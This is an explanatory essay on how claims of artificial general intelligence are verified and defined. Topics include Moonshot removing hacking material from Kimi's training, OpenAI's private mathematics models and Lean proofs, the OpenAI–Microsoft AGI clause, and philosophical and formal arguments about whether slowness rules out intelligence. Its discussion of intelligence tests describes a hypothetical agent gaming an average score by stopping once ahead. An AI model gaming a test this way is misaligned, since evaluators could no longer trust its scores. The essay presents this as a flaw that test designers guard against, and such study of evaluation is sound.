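Anthropic can use a filter because every question to Fable passes through computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Developers of open-weight models give up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that other people can run and modify the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a filter, and the developer cannot recall the files.

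Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, therefore tried to limit the model's hacking ability itself before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice environments but kept general programming. When Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts.

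The released Kimi model scored 81%, and the 90.5% score belongs to a separate version, as Constantin (2026) makes clear in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model never had the skill behind the 9.5-point difference, so nobody can unlock it by applying to a verification programme. Kimi differs from Fable in this respect, even though both might be useless to a would-be hacker.

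Most of the model's ability to break software survived the cuts. They lowered the share of tasks it solved from 90.5% to 81%, but Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more practice across hundreds of kinds of task. The score is most likely high because breaking software uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. If so, a developer who wanted to remove the ability completely might also have to remove a good deal of ordinary programming ability.

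Cutting hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data makes the model slightly less general if generality is a count of skills. But Morris and colleagues doubt that a system must pass every task, since individual people are generally intelligent despite being bad at many things. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire skills. Under that definition, the model's hacking score matters less than how readily it could learn hacking if a new owner trained it on the missing material.

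The uncut version also shows the limit of the argument from potential. It is evidence that Moonshot could build a better hacking model, but that doesn't count in K3.1 Pro's favor.

### What outsiders can check

A secret model can still produce public evidence. OpenAI published proofs with the ten August results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that marks a step the author has not proved, and Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's files contained none. Anybody can run the check to settle whether the theorems are true, even without access to Astra.

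Mitchell's worry about AI systems repeating their training data hardly applies here. All ten problems had been open for a decade or more, so the training data could not have contained finished solutions.

A proof gives readers much less information about how its author works. A reader could not tell from the Lean files alone which model wrote them, how much help it had or how many other problems it had failed to solve. OpenAI said that people had used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Willison (2026) noted at the time that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without solving them.

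In October the company did report the total, roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families answers a different one, the model made progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkably high rate for research problems, but a reader who saw only the successes could have thought the model solved every problem it was given.

Many of the October papers had Lean versions, but OpenAI warned that a few of those without one might have errors. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A human had edited one write-up, of a result on the Riemann zeta function, for readability. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

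The panel had also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether, because of the risk of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI refused, saying it needs such tests to develop tools for mathematicians. The dispute over who gets to do mathematics is serious, but it has no bearing on the model's mathematical ability.

Companies can strengthen their evidence without releasing the model. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which leading specialists set research questions from their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. But the specialists had fixed the list of problems, so readers could count the failures as well as the successes. They still had to trust OpenAI's account of how it ran the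 model.

A different unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three former medallists marked its answers independently. The Decoder reported that critics still objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design, training data or costs, and questioned whether the result was evidence of ability in other fields.

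This last objection is the most important one for AGI. A company can show that its system has a single ability by publishing the system's output, as OpenAI did with proofs. Breadth is harder to show, because the company chooses what to publish and will naturally choose its system's best subjects. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks, which works only if testers can use the system whenever they think of a new one. A few outside observers may be enough, but they must be free to set the model tasks its makers have not prepared for. In their 2023 table, Morris and colleagues state that no "public" system had reached the "Competent AGI" level, which leaves open whether a private one had.

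Open weights allow the most thorough checking, but only of the model whose weights are released. Maier pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out, which the company promised for 4 November. After that, anyone with enough hardware could test the released version. Outsiders still couldn't verify the 90.5% that Moonshot reported for the uncut version, because publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the cuts.

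### Why results from several models do not add up

Outsiders tend to credit a company's best results to its "AI" in general, even when they come from a mixture of public and private models. The AGI Society reviewers kept the Navier–Stokes proof separate from Astra's own record, and they did the same with results from older models. In their table of proposed tests, the entry for Turing's imitation game reads "Prior GPT evidence" because the results they had found came from earlier models.

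This caution is warranted even though a newer model is usually better than an older one, because generality is the claim that one system can do many different things. A law firm may employ a litigator and a tax specialist without employing anyone who can do both jobs. Similarly, if OpenAI's internal model proves theorems and Astra learns unfamiliar games, OpenAI has broad abilities as a company, but those results don't show that either model can do both.

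The same care is needed when different versions of a system share a name. The August proofs came from an internal version of Astra, which may have differed from the version customers received.

A company can legitimately combine its models by connecting them. It would need software to select which model handles a request and what happens to the answer, and would have to test the combination as a single system. Anthropic does a simple version of this when it passes some of Fable's questions to Opus, although it does so to withhold an ability rather than to add one.

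### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, whether OpenAI had achieved AGI mattered commercially, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if it had. Willison traces the arrangement to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which is too loose to settle a dispute over a valuable licence. The reported profit threshold of 2023 was at least a specific number.

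The two companies revised the terms in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the panel's verdict or on AGI itself:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's cloud service, would last until AGI.
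- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

By then, AGI would no longer end Microsoft's rights to models and products. Those rights would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, with suitable safety measures.

The panel made sense because OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration, which would have freed it from obligations, and Microsoft from a late one. The contract thus provided for outside verification, which is a condition on testing. The published terms did not require OpenAI to release a system before declaring it AGI, and they counted unreleased models meant only for internal use or research as part of the confidential research. A release requirement would have suited the contract poorly, since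 the companies needed to know whether a system was AGI to settle who could have it.

In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they dropped the link. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

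Brockman announced the "AGI era" a little over four months later. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason to contest it. By September, no payment or licence depended on whether Brockman was right.

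## Whether a very slow system can be generally intelligent

If a system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent ran on hardware a thousand times slower, it would give the same replies, just as a model gives the same answers when a company keeps it private. But a reply that took one second would now take nearly 17 minutes, and a problem that needed an hour of thought would take about six weeks.

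### The slowed-copy argument

The case for still calling the system generally intelligent runs as follows:

1. The original system is generally intelligent.
2. Slowing each of its steps a thousandfold leaves its answers unchanged.
3. Whether a system is generally intelligent depends only on its answers.
4. So the slowed copy is generally intelligent.

The starting point is only a supposition, so nobody needs to dispute it. A reader who thinks no such machine exists can imagine a human brain instead.

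The argument that a slow copy of an intelligent system is also intelligent does not depend on the claim that only answers matter. Some philosophers think it also matters how a system produces its answers, and that a machine which looked up every reply in a gigantic table would therefore not be intelligent. The argument is compatible with this view, because the copy goes through the same steps as the original in the same order. It does require the assumption that timing makes no difference.

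The claim that slowing leaves the answers unchanged is the weakest of the three. It is true of replies to a fixed question, since a chess problem or a contract will be the same in six weeks. But what a system does also depends on its inputs, and much of the world changes while a slow system is still computing. If a slowed copy is steering a car and sees a bend, it works out how far to turn the wheel only after the car has left the road. It then sees something different from what the original would have seen, so its next decision will differ too.

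This is easy to overlook because many AI systems learn in environments that wait for them to act. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding the Time to Think* that in standard reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the environment waits indefinitely for the agent's decision. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that this works well for coding and most computer use, where nothing changes until the agent acts.

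Spoken conversation is also too fast for the copy. During a five-second sentence, the copy does only as much processing as the original does in five thousandths of a second. For the copy to follow it, someone would have to record the sentence and play it back very slowly. Text stays on the page, which is one reason slowness seems so harmless in typed tests.

The argument may also lead to a conclusion its defenders would reject. If the slowed copy is generally intelligent, the same reasoning applies to a copy of it slowed again by the same factor. After the second slowing, a one-second reply takes eleven and a half days, and after the third it takes about 32 years. Some people will accept that a system this slow is generally intelligent, but anyone who doesn't has to say at what point the slowing began to matter.

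### Dennett on fast thinking

Dennett (1987) makes a philosophical case for the opposite view in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*. He begins with *Flatland*, a Victorian story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that such beings could not exist, because intelligence needs a richly connected brain, and on a flat surface even five parts cannot all connect to one another without some wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could then have any number of connections, but it would be slow.

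Dennett calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is going on in time to look after itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex it is. He means speed relative to the creature's environment. If the events that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, it could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, though in our world it would then be "worse than moronic".

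He then compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks that for this reason alone we may call the fast one a mind and not the slow one. He does not believe that anything mysterious happens above some critical speed. Slowing down the outside world, if that made sense, would have the same effect as speeding up the machine.

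Dennett also uses speed to argue that computers might never match us. He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a hundred thousand times more than the parallel computers then available. He was prepared to bet that only an organic brain could control a robot as quick and clever as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Even if he is wrong about the hardware such a robot needs, he could still be right about relative speed.

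He is less dismissive of slow machines than his remark about morons suggests. He thinks AI researchers could still claim to have uncovered the essence of mentality even if computers turned out to be too slow to be "usable in our world as genuine intelligences". This gives a defender of the slowed copy most of what they want, because the copy would have everything about a mind that interests a theorist and would only be too slow to live among us.

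Dennett's comparison with missile defence counts against the copy. In the 1980s the Reagan administration planned a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. Dennett imagines someone defending the plan by insisting that engineers could write the right software, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. Speed is clearly part of that task, but a system that can't intercept missiles has failed at only one task. The creature brought back to our world fails at nearly everything because it has to fend for itself. A model in a data centre doesn't have to, since people pay for its electricity and bring it questions.

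### Speed and the Chinese Room

Dennett was writing against a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it and the replies to it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to send back good answers without understanding a word. He concludes that no computer understands a language merely because it runs a program.

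Searle's Chinese room would be extraordinarily slow, and some critics think this is why his conclusion seems obvious. The psychologist Steven Pinker borrows an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which somebody waves a magnet, sees no light, and decides light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves much too slowly for them to be visible. Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed down mental computation until people no longer recognise it as understanding.

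Dennett thinks slowness marks a real difference between the man in the Chinese room and a fast computer running the same program, so the computer could be intelligent even though the man's slow execution of the program is not. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, holding that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness.

People's reluctance to call the slowed copy intelligent is an illusion if Pinker is right, but they should trust it if Dennett is right. The magnet could support either view, because its waves are the same kind of thing as light but nobody could see by them. People who use "intelligence" for a kind of process will tend to agree with Pinker, while people who use it for what the process lets a creature do will tend to agree with Dennett.

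Searle answered, in correspondence that Dennett quotes, that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". He accepted that a silicon device might match the brain's behaviour at full speed, but denied that this would give anyone a reason to think it had a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example that supports him. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, this would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages.

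This is a good answer if the question is about understanding. If manipulating symbols at one step a minute does not amount to understanding, it is hard to see how doing it at a billion steps a second would. By the same reasoning, if the original system understands, so does its slowed copy. But most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do. The aliens could accept that we understand our languages and still consider us too slow to drive on their roads.

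### A slow speaker, a letter writer and a fast fool

Suppose a woman who is almost completely paralysed spells out one word a minute by moving her eyes, so that a twenty-word reply takes her twenty minutes. Nobody who knows her doubts her intelligence, so slow answers cannot be enough to rule it out. However, she is a poor comparison for the slowed copy because she thinks at normal speed. She follows the conversation around her, gets jokes when everyone else does, and has usually chosen her words long before she finishes spelling them.

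Dennett mentions a closer parallel when he asks whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented, or whether their brains are "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal". He adds that slowness alone would be no less crippling. That is true, but his question makes sense only if dementia and slowness are different. A family would be relieved to hear from the doctor that their father's reasoning was slow but intact.

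Next, suppose a correspondent takes a month to answer every letter. She may think slowly, or she may think quickly and have slow post, and her readers cannot tell which. If her letters are wise and well informed on many subjects, they are good evidence of general ability. Her readers also assume that she can cook safely and chat to a neighbour, though the letters are not evidence of this. Her readers could not assume this if the same letters came from a slowed copy.

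The correspondent can partly make up for the delay by planning ahead. For example, she can write down in advance what the nurse should do if a patient's fever rises. Similarly, a slow system could write a fast program to handle routine telephone calls. Neither can prepare for everything. The credit for handling the calls would also go to the slow system and its program together.

Conversely, a dull mind that runs a million times faster than a person could try all 10,000 combinations of a bicycle lock before the person had tried the second. But a password of twenty random letters has about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 600 billion years. When a wrong guess is irreversible, as in surgery, guessing faster only causes the harm sooner. Speed is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, though it might still be necessary.

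The most plausible view is that slowness makes a system less general. The slowed copy can still work on proofs, contracts and letters, which can wait, but it can no longer drive, nurse or hold a conversation, which require timely responses. People also can't do some things that happen too fast for them, such as trading shares by hand in microseconds. This doesn't count against their generality, because most definitions of AGI take human abilities as the standard, and human tasks mostly come at a human pace. Whether the slowed copy is still general enough depends on how much of the human range of abilities a definition requires.

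Slowness also makes a system harder to test. A two-hour examination would take the copy 83 days.

### A measure without a clock

A mathematical definition leaves less room for such disagreements, because readers can check whether time appears in the formula. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formalises the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, its best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time.

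They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
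- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, which adds up its weighted rewards over all the environments.

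Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low score because it does badly in nearly every environment except chess. A simple learner that keeps statistics on which actions have worked well would score higher.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not include thinking time. It treats the agent's history as a numbered list of observations, rewards and actions, with no record of how long each took. The agent could spend a microsecond or a century choosing its third action, and the environment would not change in the meantime. A slowed copy is therefore the same agent $\pi$ as the original, so it earns the same reward in every environment and gets the same score. Legg and Hutter do give credit for learning quickly, but they measure speed by the number of turns rather than by elapsed time.

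Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing power are unavoidable, they argue, a definition does not need to mention them. If some discovery removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the immensely powerful machines that resulted were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. The highest possible score on their measure belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future, and that no computer can run.

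This reasoning accounts for efficient use of resources better than it accounts for slow responses. A rat that could reason like a person with its tiny brain would be remarkable, but it wouldn't survive if it took a month to notice a cat. A limit on thinking time would be unnecessary only if the environments in the definition already penalized slowness, but they all wait for the agent to act. A "wide range of environments" should presumably include some that keep changing while the agent thinks.

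The formula could account for time without being changed if each turn were one tick of a clock and silence counted as an action. The slowed copy would then stay silent for a thousand ticks where the original was silent for one, so it would be a different $\pi$ and score worse in environments that reward prompt action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) consider a fix of this kind in *Measuring universal intelligence*, but they object that someone would have to choose the length of the tick, and that a tick of a few seconds would be tailored to humans.

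*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises a different part of the definition, the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. Changing the weights would affect many agents' scores, but the slowed copy would still get the same score as the original.

### A test with a time limit

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result. If time is ignored, a program that tries every possibility counts as intelligent, and building an intelligent system seems easier than it is. They also consider a system more adaptable if it can produce a reasonable action quickly and improve it when given more time. They acknowledge that psychologists usually class intelligence tests as tests of potential, not speed, but they think treating the two as independent would be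 a large assumption.

They therefore designed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get an approximate score. It works in rounds:

1. The examiner chooses an environment that the agent has not seen, beginning with very simple ones.
2. The agent plays in it for a fixed period, which in the first round is one microsecond.
3. The agent's score for the round is its average reward per action. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random play earns zero on average.
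4. A good score makes the next environment more complex and a bad one makes it simpler.
5. The period grows by half, and the next round begins.

The final score is the average over all rounds, and an agent scores zero in any round that ends before it can act. An agent that needs one second per action reaches its first long enough round about three seconds into the test. A copy a thousand times slower reaches its first after about 48 minutes.

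Because the examiner averages the rewards, a fast but unintelligent agent gains nothing by making more moves. But an agent could cheat the average by acting at random until it was ahead and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer actions if the agent stops early. An agent that is rewarded for a single action in the first second of a one-minute test and then stops gets no credit for that action.

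The longer the test lasts, the less speed matters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that if the examiner stopped after a few microseconds, a human would score zero, the same as a random agent, while a very fast superintelligence would already have a positive score. After several minutes, the human would have a positive score too. This makes it hard to defend any particular time limit as neutral. They also offer a version that counts actions instead of seconds, and suggest that using both kinds of test could show how an individual's speed and intelligence are related.

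### Two agents that press the same buttons

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare two agents that behave identically except that one is slower. A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The agents, Quick and Slow, each have a panel with three buttons. The left button subtracts a point, the middle one does nothing and the right one adds a point, so random pressing scores zero on average.

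Neither agent knows this. Both press the left button first. If a press earns a point, they press the same button again. Otherwise they move one button to the right, or back to the left button if they were on the right-hand one. Their first three presses score −1, 0 and 1, and each later press scores 1. After *k* presses, where *k* is at least two, an agent has *k* − 3 points, an average of (*k* − 3)/*k* per press. Quick takes one second per press and Slow takes twenty.

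| Length of test | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 60 presses each | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 minute | 60 presses, average 0.95 | 3 presses, average 0 |
| 10 minutes | 600 presses, average 0.995 | 30 presses, average 0.9 |
| 100 minutes | 6,000 presses, average 0.9995 | 300 presses, average 0.99 |

If Quick and Slow also make the same choices in every other environment, they have the same universal intelligence. Slow does no better than a random agent in a one-minute test, but nearly ties with Quick in a 100-minute test. Slow is equally skilled in both, but has less chance to show its skill in shorter tests.

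Now suppose that the payoffs move to different buttons every 30 seconds. Quick loses at most two presses finding the paying button again, then collects points until the next move. Slow presses only three times a minute, and two times out of three the payoffs have moved since its last press. Slow therefore gets different rewards than Quick does, so the same rule leads it to press different buttons. The two agents made the same choices only when the panel didn't change between presses, and the slowed-copy argument fails for the same reason in a world that changes between a system's actions.

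The anytime test would not reveal this, because its environments also pause until the agent acts, and only the length of the round is limited. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) allows the environment to change at any step of the agent's computation, so an agent that deliberates for a long time may miss something while it thinks. Researchers have since built tests with changing environments for language models.

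### Scarce resources and explicit budgets

Some researchers include limits on things like time and resources in their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote several of these definitions to disagree with them. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote of appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, defined intelligence in 1995 as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On a natural reading of Wang's definition, a system needs intelligence because it cannot work through every possibility, so AIXI, which has unlimited resources, would not qualify as intelligent.

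Under Wang's definition, the slowed copy looks worse because it does not adapt to its slowness. People who know they are slow start early, skip small talk and settle for a rough answer. The copy does none of this, since by hypothesis it goes through every step that the original would. If it could see a clock and adapt, its answers would differ from the original's, and the premise that they stay the same would be false for a second reason. Muppidi and colleagues train game-playing agents to make this sort of adjustment by choosing how long to plan before each move.

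Legg and Hutter quote Ben Goertzel's definition of intelligence as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't mention resources. He also claimed that a system he was developing could, with enough resources, perform arbitrarily well by the ranking of agents from which Legg and Hutter derived their measure. A slow system could satisfy a claim of this form, because it may need only better hardware. But "enough" could be more than anybody has, so the claim is of little use in judging a real machine unless someone states the amount.

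Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, includes a resource budget in the definition of general intelligence. He writes "AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*)" to say that a system *A* is generally intelligent relative to a family of tasks *T*, the probability *μ* of meeting each task (*μ* was the environment in the earlier formula), a performance measure Π and a budget *B*. The budget limits computing, memory, the number of trials, tool use and elapsed time. The system must satisfy nine axioms, including ones on breadth, learning and robustness. Majumdar argues that a claim of generality without a budget is unstable, because the same system may pass with one budget and fail with another.

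The axiom on breadth requires a system to reach a certain score on at least a certain share of the tasks it might meet. Suppose the share is 90%, and the slowed copy fails a task only when it misses a deadline. The copy satisfies the axiom if one task in twenty has a deadline it cannot meet, but not if one in five does. A bigger time budget would help with a translation that nobody needs until next year, but not with the car on the bend, where the deadline depends on the road.

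Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that don't specify the tasks and the budget are undefined rather than false. This is a little severe, because people often leave a standard of comparison unstated and still understand one another. For example, they can agree that a giraffe is tall without saying what they are comparing it to. When people talk about AGI, they usually have in mind human tasks done at roughly human speed.

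His axioms don't explain why that pace should be the standard. They also allow a claimant to leave a resource out of the budget when it doesn't matter, and defenders and critics of the slowed copy disagree about whether time matters. But the axioms do make it possible to state a claim honestly. A developer could announce that a system was generally intelligent with a budget of one month per task, and customers would know that it was too slow to drive a car.

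## How speed is scored in tests modelled on human intelligence tests

Majumdar lets whoever makes the claim choose the time budget. Psychologists already have a time budget for the tasks in an intelligence test, because they know roughly how fast people do them. Hendrycks and colleagues use that human pace as the standard for speed, one of the ten equally weighted domains in their AGI score.

### Ten simple tasks

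The speed domain consists of ten abilities, each worth 1% of the total score. A system earns the point for an ability if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and otherwise gets nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned the same points.

| Ability | Sample task | Points for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Find the pairs that add up to 10 in a list of digits | 0 |
| Comparing | Spot the mismatched names in two lists | 0 |
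| Reading | Read a passage for 60 seconds, then answer a question about it | 1 |
| Writing | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 1 |
| Arithmetic | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 | 1 |
| Simple reaction | Say "beep" on hearing the letter Q | 0 |
| Choice reaction | Type L or R to show which way an arrow points | 0 |
| Inspection | Find the one character that differs between two strings | 0 |
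| Judging | Say whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger | 0 |
| Using a pointer | Close all the tabs in a browser window, one by one | 0 |

The tasks are meant to be trivial, so that test-takers differ only in how long they take. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count unnecessary "thinking" towards the time limit. For example, a model that deliberates for forty seconds before answering that half of 72 is 36 fails, even though its answer is correct.

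A system gets no extra credit for beating the human pace by a wide margin. One suggested test of reading speed is how long a model takes to begin replying to a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need five hours. A model that starts replying within a minute is about 300 times faster, but it earns the same single point as one that takes four hours, and it cannot use the surplus to make up for being slow with a mouse. (The mouse can be virtual.)

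Full marks are harder to get than "average adult" suggests, because about half of well-educated adults are slower than average on any one of these tasks. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would pass all ten. The true share is higher because people who are quick at one task tend to be quick at others, but many professors would probably still fail. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person, not just someone with a degree.

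### Why GPT-4 and GPT-5 got the same score

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both read, wrote and did simple sums faster than people, but scored zero on the other speed tests. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not process images or sound, while GPT-5 could, but slowly. A zero for speed can therefore mean either that a system was too slow or that it could not do the task.

Some sample tasks for the failed abilities need only text. GPT-4 could presumably have compared two typed numbers quickly enough, so the zeros probably reflect a requirement to be quick with pictures and sounds as well. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the response times behind the scores, so this is hard to confirm.

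Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, and Laura Hiscott discuss GPT-5's slowness in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an article for the magazine AI Frontiers. They attribute part of it to the model's habit of reasoning at length about tasks that don't need it. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, in which the software decides how long to think. It may therefore have lost some points because of poor decisions about when to think, which a developer could correct without making the network faster. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix the shortfall in speed.

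These results are from 2025, and the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework gives no scores for later models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better with a good harness but doubts that it would reach 100% in every domain. The score of 3 out of 10 may not hold for GPT-6 Astra.

### A children's test taken by AI agents

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten browser tasks inspired by the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a standard clinical test. Two of them measure processing speed. In Coding, the child or agent uses a table of symbols to translate as many items as possible before time runs out. In Symbol Search, the child or agent looks for given symbols among others.

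Shen and colleagues converted the results to a scale on which the average child of a given age scores 100 and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. Compared with children aged 7, 10, 13 and 16, GPT-5.4 scored between 52 and 79 for processing speed and between 167 and 180 for working memory. The other five models also scored below average for speed at every age.

This looks like a dramatic weakness, but the test has several problems as a measure of speed:

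- The agents worked through a simulated browser, so the time limit covered the harness as well as the model.
- The scores count correct answers within the limit. GPT-5.4 also did very badly on visual puzzles such as arranging blocks, so it may have misread the symbols instead of reading them slowly.
- The norms come from children who took the clinical test, which has different items and usually involves a pencil.
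- Shen and colleagues were studying whether agents can imitate children, and had told each agent what age to be.

Despite these problems, the gap between memory and speed is large enough to be meaningful. A child who could repeat any string of digits perfectly but was among the slowest in the country at matching symbols would be very unusual.

### Time limits in other domains

Speed also affects scores outside the speed domain. Hendrycks and colleagues give 6% of the total for fluency in retrieving memories, which they test with tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in one minute. A system has to match what a typical well-educated adult produces in the time allowed. Another 1% is for natural conversation, which requires a system to talk without long delays or too many interruptions.

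A system a thousand times slower than a person would lose all of these points and score at most 83%, compared with 90% if slowness affected only the speed domain. It would probably also lose a point for keeping a musical beat and another for the dual n-back test, in which the test-taker follows a stream of pictures and a stream of sounds at once and reports repeats.

One of the timed tests awards a point for naming objects quickly, and part of it requires a Stroop effect of less than 90 milliseconds. The Stroop effect is the extra time people need to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Because the effect is a difference between two response times, a system that took exactly one minute over every word would have a Stroop effect of zero. It would pass this part of the test despite being slow, though presumably not the slideshow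 of objects that goes with it.

### Averages that punish a single weakness

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten domain scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system make up for a complete failure in one domain with strength in the others. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

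$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_{10}^{\,p}}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the domain scores, written as fractions of full marks. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, 10 divided by the sum of 1/*s* over the domains. A weak domain pulls the result down more as *p* decreases.

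Suppose a system has full marks in nine domains and GPT-5's 30% for speed. Its arithmetic mean is (900 + 30)/10, or 93%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 0.3, about 89%, and its harmonic mean is 10/(9 + 1/0.3), about 81%. If the system gets nothing for speed, its arithmetic mean is still 90%, but the other two means fall to zero.

| Speed score, with 100% in the other nine domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
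|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 93% | 89% | 81% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He takes it as a good sign that these figures are close to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning tests, such as GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, because it involves only two models and there is no reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to equal an average of ten abilities.

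GPT-5's low result is mainly due to its zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from one session to the next. Its speed score has little effect. In Fourati's figures, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16%. Full marks for speed would raise this to only about 18%, while a score of 30% for memory storage would raise it to about 55%.

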